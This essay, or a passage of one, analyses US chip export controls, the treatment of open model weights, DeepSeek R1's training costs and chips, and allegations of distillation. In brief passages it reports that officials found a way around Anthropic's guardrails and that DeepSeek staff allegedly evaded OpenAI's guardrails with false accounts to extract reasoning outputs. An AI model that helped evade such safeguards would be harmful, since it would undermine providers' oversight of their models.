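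Liang apparently returned to the subject at a meeting with investors in May 2026. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a transcript leaked on 23 July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang described them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In the minutes, Liang attributes every difference from the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. He puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. At the 13.8-fold rate above, a twentyfold shortage of chips would mean a lag of about 14 months. This falls within Liang's range, but the minutes are too loosely worded to treat the match as a test.

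Export controls do not explain the whole shortage. According to the minutes, China also invests less in AI, and DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest in use even if it spent all the money it had just raised on computing. Computing power is also probably not the only constraint. In the extracts that Momentum Works translated from the same meeting, Liang says that Chinese companies are behind on high-quality labelled data because they started later, and that neither money nor chips would help them catch up much faster.

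### The predictions of early 2025

Several of these writers made checkable forecasts, and Amodei's most important one concerned reinforcement learning, the stage that turned V3 into R1. Companies had only begun spending on it, so going from $100,000 to $1 million still brought large gains, and any company with a good base model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as the leading companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

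Allen said it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of "more than a year or two", even with extremely aggressive controls (Fortune, 2025). He expected controls to matter most over the next few increases in developers' computing use, to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as much.

| Forecast | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Only for a short time can several companies make good reasoning models. | Amodei, January 2025 | Chinese reasoning models stay near-frontier after the leaders have greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. |
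| The gap in chips, then perhaps two- or threefold between DeepSeek and major American developers, grows greatly with the next clusters. | Amodei, January 2025 | The ratio stays the same or falls. |
| Smugglers cannot supply China on the scale of a million chips. | Amodei, January 2025 | Tens of billions of dollars' worth of banned chips reach China. |
| If new models take 100,000 chips to train, Chinese frontier development suffers significantly. | Heim and Huang, January 2025 | Chinese developers keep matching models of that size. |
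| The American lead in hardware becomes "clear and compounding" as Chinese stockpiles age. | Foundation for American Innovation, January 2025 | China's share of total computing power rises. |
| China keeps making good models, but fewer of them and for fewer users. | Heim on Just Security, February 2025 | China supports as many strong developers as the United States and serves as many people. |
| The American lead does not exceed a year or two. | Allen of CSIS, March 2025 | The lead grows well beyond two years. |

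Amodei and Heim agree about policy but make different forecasts. In April 2025 Heim wrote that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that this would not be decisive. Amodei expected Chinese companies to fall behind the leading developers unless they obtained far more chips. An excellent Chinese model in 2026 would count against Amodei's forecast but fit Heim's prediction that such models would keep appearing.

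Amodei's case also depends on his forecast that systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If only the United States and its allies had such systems, they could use them to build still better ones and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A year's delay would therefore matter a great deal if this happened within that year. A later Brookings commentary assumes that nothing so dramatic is imminent and concludes that controls on the best chips make less sense because they give Chinese chipmakers the high end of a huge market.

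### Can "wait longer" excuse any result?

The time-lag argument is hard to test because whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, a defender of the controls can say that it used old chips and that the effect will come later. Heim anticipated this problem on the Just Security podcast, saying that people should not expect the controls to start working in their second year and put China out of the race, because training one competitive model would always be easier than training ten and serving billions of users. This makes the claim less dependent on timing, but testing it still requires counting the models, users and chips.

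The argument about old stock also works only for a limited time. If a new generation of chips takes two to three years to arrive, H800s bought before the October 2023 rule should have become a handicap between late 2025 and late 2026. A defender of the controls who still blamed the H800 after that would need to explain why the ageing chips had not held their owners back.

Loopholes are another excuse for the controls, and a more reasonable one, because the policy kept changing. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would license sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report from June 2026 that large technology companies were increasingly buying banned B300s directly. Models trained on such chips are little guide to what strict controls would do, though they are some evidence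 of whether governments can keep controls strict. A policy that works only with perfect enforcement is partly to blame when enforcement fails.

Allen asks how far ahead China might be without the controls, a question that is harder to test. He notes that before the controls began, leading Chinese companies were filing more AI patents than their American counterparts, publishing nearly as many highly cited papers and spending nearly as much on data centres. He thinks that without the controls China might be in front by now. He adds that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it sold to China would have been one fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States. Both points make it plausible that the controls helped. But no Chinese success could disprove the claim that China would have done even better without them, so this argument cannot replace the forecasts.

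Two kinds of evidence could refute the view. If China's total computing power caught up with America's while the rules were in force, the controls would have failed to limit chips. If China remained far behind in chips but its developers matched several successive generations of American models, and served users just as widely and cheaply, the controls would have limited chips without limiting AI. Critics already claim something close to the second. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months in 2026, while Washington was tightening the rules. A gap that small, if it holds up, is a serious problem for Amodei's forecast. To refute Heim's, critics would also have to show that the chip shortage no longer limited how many models Chinese companies train or how many people they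 serve.

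## The view that chip controls cannot reach weights once they are published

While critics and defenders of the chip controls mostly argued about how DeepSeek had trained R1, other observers thought the publication of its weights mattered more. They argued that, whether or not chip controls hold back training, the controls have no effect on a file that anyone may copy. People who had downloaded R1 would still have had it even if the United States had closed every gap in its chip rules the next day.

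American officials had already accepted much of this view when R1 appeared. Their AI Diffusion Framework, issued the week before, created a new export control on model weights but excluded published weights.

### How the AI Diffusion Framework treated weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau used training compute as a proxy for ability because models of a given design generally perform better with more of it. The count included later fine-tuning but not data collection and preparation. The Bureau knew of no published model that had passed this threshold, and DeepSeek had used far less compute for R1.

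The Bureau expected to refuse most licence applications. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The licence requirement also extended to closed models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology, so in principle it could have covered a very large Chinese model.

The Bureau was strict because weights are easy to copy. It wrote that after even one diversion it would be difficult to prevent further spread, and that a terrorist group could gain permanent access to all of the model's capabilities. The Bureau was concerned with theft and smuggling, but weights can be copied just as easily after their owner publishes them.

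| Weights | Licence needed? | The Bureau's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Yes, with the exceptions for partners | A single leak could be permanent. |
| Closed, trained with fewer operations | No | Companies already stored such models around the world, and foreign developers offered them too. |
| Published, of any size | No | The benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. |
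| Published, then retrained by someone who keeps the result private | No, up to a limit on the extra training | Users need to adapt open models. |
| Closed, but weaker than the best published model | No | Nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. |

The operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set conditions for data centres that stored controlled weights. The centres had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, limit how fast information could leave through each interface, and have no windows in their server rooms. These guidelines did not apply, however, to the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", so a company could break them by storing a model insecurely but not by publishing it online.

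The exemption for published weights follows from the general principle that American export law does not cover published software and technology, as National Law Review explains. The Bureau also gave reasons specific to AI. Small research groups need open weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build products such as translation tools. Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model for dangers.

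The Bureau made these judgements "for now". It noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and said the government would keep watching and might act if the risks grew. So the Framework is good evidence that officials saw no point in guarding a capability already available to everyone, but weaker evidence that governments can never restrict publication, because the Bureau chose not to try.

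### Why each strong open release narrowed the control

The American control exempted weaker closed models, using a threshold that depended on what others had published. A closed model needed a licence only if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations and at least as many as were needed to train a model that matched the best published one on widely used benchmarks.

Suppose American companies have three closed models, trained with 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and the best published model is only as capable as one trained with fewer than 10²⁶. All three closed models need export licences. If a developer then publishes a model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the smallest of the three no longer needs a licence. If a later release raises that figure to 6 × 10²⁶, the second no longer needs one either. The effect is the same whether the developer is in California or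 Hangzhou. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the threshold could "float upwards" in this way.

The allowance for retraining published models could rise too. A developer could retrain published weights with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of *P*, whichever was greater, and keep the result private without a licence.

R1 shows a mismatch in this design. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau said it would free closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, which is a test of ability, but the operative text counts operations. DeepSeek had reached R1's level with far fewer than 10²⁶, so a literal reader could conclude that *P* was also below 10²⁶ and that R1 freed nothing. *P* might be higher if it meant the computing a typical developer needed for the same result. The Bureau left the question to its own guidance and to technical opinions from two government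 bodies. On either reading R1 changed little in practice, since models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations were already free. The narrowing would have mattered more as published models improved.

The Framework also gave developers a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that if a country outside the group of close partners trained an advanced model on American-controlled hardware, the weights could fall under American rules unless it released them to everyone. CSIS calls open release an "escape hatch". There is no sign that anyone published a model for this reason, and commercial motives were probably much stronger, but the incentive worked against the rule's purpose because weights are impossible to control once they are published.

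### The rescission in May 2025

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Framework. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, so the licence for closed weights never came into use.

The Department promised a replacement, but at the time issued only guidance, nearly all of it about chips. It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, described signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China, and warned of the consequences of letting Chinese developers train models on American hardware. None of the guidance put a new limit on weights. Two months later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that encouraged American developers to release open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington came to see advanced open models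 as having geostrategic value.

The rescission removed the only American rule written specifically for weights, but it made no difference to R1 or any other published model.

### A hosted model can be switched off

In June 2026 the government showed how much more it could do about a model that stays on its developer's servers. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes these as the company's latest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for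 all customers worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's guardrails, the filters and monitors that a provider runs around a hosted model. The company said it had watched a demonstration that revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. The government did not publicly respond to the company's account, and Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company still had no explanation when it restored access on 1 July.

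The Commerce Department lifted the requirement after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Within 19 days the government had stopped two models, obtained changes and allowed them back. None of those steps would work for R1, because DeepSeek could close its own app and website but could not switch off other people's copies or add guardrails to them.

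The episode was a mixed success for controls on hosted models. The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. It treated the use of a model as an export, although customers never received the weights. The 2025 Framework, by contrast, had placed no new restrictions on APIs, so that people abroad could benefit from American models while the weights stayed protected.

A June commentary in Lawfare calls the directive the first US export control on a model rather than on chips, and adds that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights the next day. The Foreign Policy In Focus article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the reversal doesn't prove it, since officials may have lifted the order because they got the safeguards they wanted.

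### Where export controls can still act

Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026) that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". His position is more moderate than the claim that open weights have made export controls useless.

A chokepoint has to be something that a government can withhold. For open models, the channels and rules described so far suggest five candidates.

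- **Chips for training.** A government can make it slower or more expensive to build the next model. This is what the existing chip rules try to do.
- **Weights before publication.** Until the developer posts them, it can guard the files, and a government with authority over the developer can require a licence or a delay.
- **Private improvements.** Someone may take an open model, train it much further and keep the result. The Framework would have controlled the weights of some such models, since its exemption covered only a limited amount of extra training.
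- **Hosted access to stronger models.** Developers can use a closed model's answers for distillation. Limits on who may use the closed model could slow the next open release, although the June directive shows how many ordinary customers a broad limit can affect.
- **Chips for running the model.** A shortage of hardware limits how many people a company can serve with weights it already has.

Each of these affects how soon a new model appears or how widely people can use it, but none retrieves copies that people have already downloaded. The last also has little effect on small models such as R1's distilled versions.

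Export law is also limited because it governs what leaves a country or what foreigners make with its technology, whereas an American who downloads R1 is bringing it in from abroad. So by the summer of 2026, officials in Washington were discussing other powers. A September article in Lawfare describes pressure to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". Such measures could push Chinese models out of American companies' products, but they would do much less about copies on personal computers and have little force in countries that do not follow American policy.

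### Limiting release before publication

People who accept that published weights cannot be recalled disagree about what to do next. Some conclude that governments should act earlier. Delaying a release by mistake makes the developer and its users wait, but a mistaken release cannot be undone. If a model might help people make biological weapons, this difference is a good reason to examine it before release, even when the danger is uncertain.

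Ball says that in 2024, before R1's release, Congress nearly included the ENFORCE Act in the annual defence bill, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open models. He adds that prominent proposals from the AI safety community, some with government funding, would have gone about as far.

More recent proposals are milder. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, whatever its origin. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would still require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before people use them. Özcan and colleagues would combine technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society. The timing of such duties matters a great deal for open models, because the publisher of weights has to find faults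 before release, while the provider of a hosted model can correct them afterward. The publisher also has to assume that some users will remove any protections it adds.

Export controls are a clumsy way to restrict the release of model weights. A Just Security article explains that a developer that had to keep weights from certain foreigners would need to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, which would end open release in the usual sense. The same controls would do little about misuse at home. They also raise a constitutional question in the United States, where the government has limited power to restrain publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless.

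The more serious problem is that American law cannot stop DeepSeek from releasing models. Michael Schiffer argued in Just Security in August 2026 that ending open development in the United States probably would not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and small companies cannot afford to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on an expensive closed one. If they can't get an American open model, they will adapt a Chinese one. Whether Beijing or the Chinese companies might restrict releases themselves is a separate question.

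Schiffer's objection is strong against a ban that only the United States adopts, but weaker against testing, which may delay a release by weeks rather than stop it. Its strength also depends on how many developers can make a dangerous model. If five can and four agree to wait, the fifth still decides when everyone gets it, but if only one can, its government can delay everyone's access for a while. Chip controls might help because defenders such as Heim expect them to leave China with fewer strong developers. Someone could therefore believe that chip controls do nothing about published weights and still support them, because a release limit would then need the agreement of fewer laboratories.

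### Accepting the spread and building defences

The other response is to assume that abilities will spread and to prepare for their misuse. In January 2025 Ball argued that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks until models became capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks. He thought R1 and o1 had not reached that point. Open models let researchers study how AI works and let organisations use it where data rules make closed services impractical. They could also be a source of American influence, but at the time only Meta was publishing frontier models in the United States.

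Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former OpenAI board member, made the more general case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She starts from the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described, in which later developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing power and therefore supervise ever more people. Toner argues that governments should instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to strengthen society's defences.

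In practice, a government would watch the leading models closely. When one first showed a worrying skill, officials would expect many people to have it soon. If the model could find software flaws, they could give defenders early access to it and speed up repairs. If it could help with dangerous biology, they could tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA and improve outbreak detection.

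The plan depends on the length of the buffer. Companies can fix some software in days, but a country may need years to improve its public health system. If Chinese companies publish their best models and trail by only two or three months, as the Asia Society estimates, that may be nearly all the time defenders get after an ability first becomes public. Defenders would have longer if developers told governments about a new ability before releasing the model that has it. Anything that slows the followers, including chip controls, also lengthens the buffer, so a government can keep the controls while it adapts.

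Some advocates of defence would give chips a much smaller role. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that the debate over chip denial neglects the places where AI meets the outside world, such as cloud services, APIs, identity checks, monitoring and security tools. A criminal with a downloaded model still has to get into a bank or computer network, which its owner can protect whatever model the criminal uses.

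American technology companies made a related argument in a joint letter on 24 July 2026. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, and, according to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot.

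The signatories concede the main premise of the case for limiting release. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they reject prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared data and testing tools. They also ask lawmakers to target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

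The list of signatories grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 at the launch and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 the next day, including OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

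Many of those on the list stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the general strategy, in which a company helps make one product cheap so that customers buy more of a complementary product. Anthropic's absence fits its interests just as well, since it sells access to closed models. These interests don't make either side wrong, but the length of the list is better evidence of how the industry is structured than of how risky open weights are.

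The argument that defenders need open weights is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. It is harder to apply to biology, because people cannot patch the human body as they patch software. Even where defenders need a capable model, the weights do not have to be public, since a provider could give vetted defenders hosted access. The letter's point about single points of failure partly answers this objection. Six weeks earlier, customers around the world had lost access to two of Anthropic's models in one evening because of a government letter, while anyone running a downloaded model could carry on working.

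Ball had changed his emphasis by then. After advising the White House, he had become head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In July 2026 he responded to Kimi K3 by calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he meant that they discourage investment in frontier models. He also feared that a world of free models would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. OpenAI sells closed models, although it signed the letter defending open ones that same month.

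Truth on the Market replies that free models are no threat if customers still pay for the best ones, and that if customers switch, this is ordinary competition. The reply does not address timing. A developer that spends billions on a model has to earn the money back before an equally good free one appears. Free copies may do little to discourage a developer that has two years to do this. Ball's worry is much more plausible if the developer has only two or three months, which would also leave defenders very little time to prepare.

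## How much US technology went into R1

DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips, so American technology clearly went into it, but people dispute how much and whether the export rules allowed it. DeepSeek says it used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Critics suspect that the company also had banned chips and that it trained its models on answers from American models. Much of the suspicion began with the reported training cost of less than $6 million, which many people doubted was enough for a near-frontier model.

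### What the training runs cost

DeepSeek measures training in GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour). According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training V3 took 180,000 H800 GPU hours per trillion tokens of text. The full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours, or about 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 hours training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 turning it into an assistant. It multiplied the total hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get the widely cited training cost of $5.576 million.

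That figure excludes the reinforcement learning that produced R1. DeepSeek published the cost of that stage months later, in the supplement to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, and used another 5,000 GPU hours to create training data.

| Stage | Chips and hours | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
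|---|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,048 for about 1,300 hours | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | no figure | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | no figure | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for R1 | no figure | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The last three stages, which turned V3 into R1, took 147,000 GPU hours and cost $294,000, about 5% of the total. Some reports gave the number of chips as 648, the result of dropping the asterisk from the paper's "64*8", which presumably means 64 servers with eight chips each. The cost table shows that the correct number is 512. Running 512 chips for 198 hours makes 101,376 GPU hours, which matches DeepSeek's entry, while 648 chips would make about 128,000.

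The $6 million covers both stages of R1's training, and nearly all of it went on the larger stage that came before the final run. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* wrongly describes it as the cost of the final run alone. The total is still well below the tens of millions of dollars that Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives as the likely cost of rival models.

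Epoch AI checked the V3 figures soon after R1's release and found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated them. It estimated how many operations the training required and compared this with what 2,048 H800s could do in 55 days. The chips would have run at about 23% of their theoretical speed, which Epoch AI attributes to the heavy traffic between chips that V3's sparse experts cause. A company hiding chips would more likely report too few hours for the work, but DeepSeek's reported hours are, if anything, high.

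Epoch AI was less accurate about the reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek had not yet published a cost. It guessed $1 million, more than three times the later figure. It assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers for each round of training, whereas the revised paper reports 512, but it must also have greatly underestimated the chip time each answer took, which partly offset the first error.

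### What the figures leave out

The $5.576 million is not a sum that anyone paid. It is what the final run would have cost a customer who rented the chips, and DeepSeek warned in the V3 report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The two sets of figures leave out at least the following:

- Failed attempts and trial runs. Before training R1, DeepSeek tested its method on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.
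- Some of the models that helped to make V3 and R1. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with an early model from the R1 series, and neither cost table has an entry for that model.
- The purchase of chips, servers and buildings, except so far as the assumed rent covers them.
- Salaries, including those of the people who rewrote and checked R1's examples of readable working.
- The chips that run the finished model for users.

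SemiAnalysis puts DeepSeek's spending on chips at more than $500 million, about 90 times the published cost of training V3. CyberScoop reports that High-Flyer gave the company at least $420 million in initial funding. Both figures are compatible with the published training cost, because they relate to building a whole company, while the training cost covers two months' rent on 2,048 chips.

The final run also used only a small part of the hardware's yearly capacity. In a year, 2,048 chips supply about 18 million GPU hours, of which V3 took 2.8 million. The rest was available for experiments, even if DeepSeek had no other chips. The published cost is therefore a poor guide to the resources needed to develop DeepSeek's methods, though it is a fair guide to those needed to repeat the run once the methods are known. Chip controls affect the development of new methods much more than the repetition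 of a known run.

### Thirty times below the American threshold

The AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold for controlling closed weights at 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek did not publish a total for V3, but there is a standard way to estimate one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so the calculation is:

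6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the estimate does not have to be precise. The per-token figure from DeepSeek's engineers, which counts some extra work, gives 3.7 × 10²⁴. R1's reinforcement learning would have added only about 0.2 × 10²⁴ if the chips had worked as fast as they did during V3's main training. Even wrongly counting all 671 billion parameters as active would give 6 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold.

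A fixed threshold covers less over time because methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, work that once took 10²⁶ operations takes about a thirtieth as many after three years. Officials can lower the threshold to keep up, but it then also covers weaker models it isn't meant to cover. Epoch AI notes that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took around twice as much computing to train as V3 and performs significantly worse, so any threshold low enough to cover V3 would also have covered that version of Llama 3.

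Reasoning models add to the problem because the last stage of training changes them greatly while using little computing. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An official who looked only at the operations count would have seen little change.

Distillation takes very little computation compared with what the Framework allowed. DeepSeek's largest distilled model has 70 billion parameters, and its roughly 800,000 training samples averaged about 5,400 tokens. Three passes through them take roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations. The Framework let developers use at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations to retrain a published model privately, more than 3,000 times as many.

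The Bureau of Industry and Security did not design its threshold to catch R1, which would have been exempt anyway as a published model. A count of operations is also practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It works best as a rough way to pick out the largest projects, and R1 shows that a smaller project can produce a model close to the frontier.

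### Which chips DeepSeek had

Claims about the number of DeepSeek's chips range from about 2,000 to 60,000. The best-known official accusation is in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in April 2025. The table sorts the main claims by source and strength of evidence.

| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 10,000 A100s, built before the rules covered them | An and colleagues, who ran it | Strong. They described it in 2024, before the dispute began. |
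| 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1 | DeepSeek | Fairly strong. It is the company's own word, but the arithmetic fits. |
| About 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation | SemiAnalysis | Moderate. It is an outside estimate of the chips DeepSeek could use. |
| H100s, which the rules barred from October 2022 | SemiAnalysis and US officials | Disputed. Nvidia denies it. |
| "Tens of thousands" of restricted chips | House Select Committee on the CCP | Weak as evidence of a breach, because some of the chips were legal when sold. |
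| Blackwell chips, a newer generation | An unnamed US official | Unverified, and about a later model. |

Much confusion comes from treating the Hopper generation's H100, H800 and H20 as one chip. Alexandr Wang, who headed the American data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The German technology site heise suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. The difference matters because an H100 in China would probably mean a breach of export rules, while an H800 bought in summer 2023 would not. SemiAnalysis's breakdown, as reported by TechSpot, is 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s, all shared between DeepSeek and High-Flyer. The figure of 60,000 chips in some accounts is presumably the 50,000 plus the older A100s.

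The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted" from export to China. When the committee published, the restrictions covered the H800 and, as of a week earlier, the H20. Nvidia had sold both to China lawfully, so the statement could be true even if DeepSeek never broke a rule. The committee was less cautious in a later report, writing that its 2025 investigation had "revealed" training on restricted Nvidia chips.

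Nvidia says DeepSeek lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The hardware news site 3DTested reports that Nvidia was responding to an allegation that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, and it may not know where every chip ends up after the first sale.

Huot-Marchand (2025) reported in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* that the committee also investigated Nvidia. The investigation led to a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, to the Commerce Secretary, which argues that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of the H800 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). If so, R1 benefited from American expert support as well as American hardware. The letter adds that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer.

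The letter quotes two phrases from Nvidia's records about V3's efficient training, one on the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and one on the 2.788 million GPU hours. Both appear word for word in DeepSeek's public report on V3. Nvidia's staff may have copied them from there, so the phrases don't independently confirm the GPU hours or show what the engineers did. Other documents may be more informative. But the letter's complaint is that DeepSeek did so well with H800s, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that it secretly trained V3 on better chips.

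The claim about Blackwell dates from February 2026. Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* quotes a senior Trump administration official as saying that DeepSeek had used the chips to train a model it was about to release. The official would not say how the government knew, and Nvidia declined to comment. If true, the claim is evidence about how well the United States enforced its rules in 2025 and 2026, but it has no bearing on R1, which DeepSeek had released a year earlier.

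Researchers at the University of Virginia write in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that they have no technical evidence that DeepSeek evaded the controls. They also could not confirm DeepSeek's claim that it used 2,048 H800s, although they calculated that its methods would produce the reported efficiency on that hardware. A finished model carries no clear record of the chips that trained it, so to test the claim properly, someone would have to buy the same chips, rewrite DeepSeek's software and see whether it ran as fast. The researchers suggest that investigators would learn more from a company's electricity use, materials and staffing.

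On this evidence, DeepSeek most likely trained R1 on chips the controls had allowed, namely A100s from before the first rule and H800s from the year when Nvidia could sell them. It may also have had H100s, which would have been useful for experiments, but its reported training runs would have needed only about 4% of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate. If it did have H100s, the rules were poorly enforced as well as late. Either way, R1 depended on American-designed hardware, so it does not show what a Chinese company could do with Chinese chips alone.

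### DeepSeek's account of its training data

A developer can also draw on American technology without importing hardware, through distillation. DeepSeek says in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Some of those pages, however, contained "a significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of this training.

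Such accidental copying does not explain R1's reasoning well. The base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced o1, so any OpenAI text in it came from earlier models. The paper attributes R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work to reinforcement learning. The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's reasoning early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. A model trained on copies of o1's reasoning would probably have shown the habit from the start. But these are DeepSeek's own measurements, and outsiders cannot inspect the data behind them.

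DeepSeek's denial covers only the base model. R1's later training used about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly taken from the data used to train V3 as an assistant. The supplement does not rule out that some of these samples came from American models. Copying is also most tempting for this kind of material, because the alternative is paying people to write and grade thousands of conversations.

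### What American companies allege

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating possible distillation soon after R1's release. In its April 2025 report, the House committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. According to CyberScoop, the committee relied on American industry leaders, who said DeepSeek staff had opened dozens of accounts under false names, and on an unnamed OpenAI executive, who wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's guardrails to extract "reasoning outputs". The executive's accusation is the most relevant to R1, since OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from its customers.

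OpenAI returned to the subject in a February 2026 memo to the committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and saying it had detected new methods of hiding the activity (Taipei Times, 2026). The memo was mainly about DeepSeek's next generation of models.

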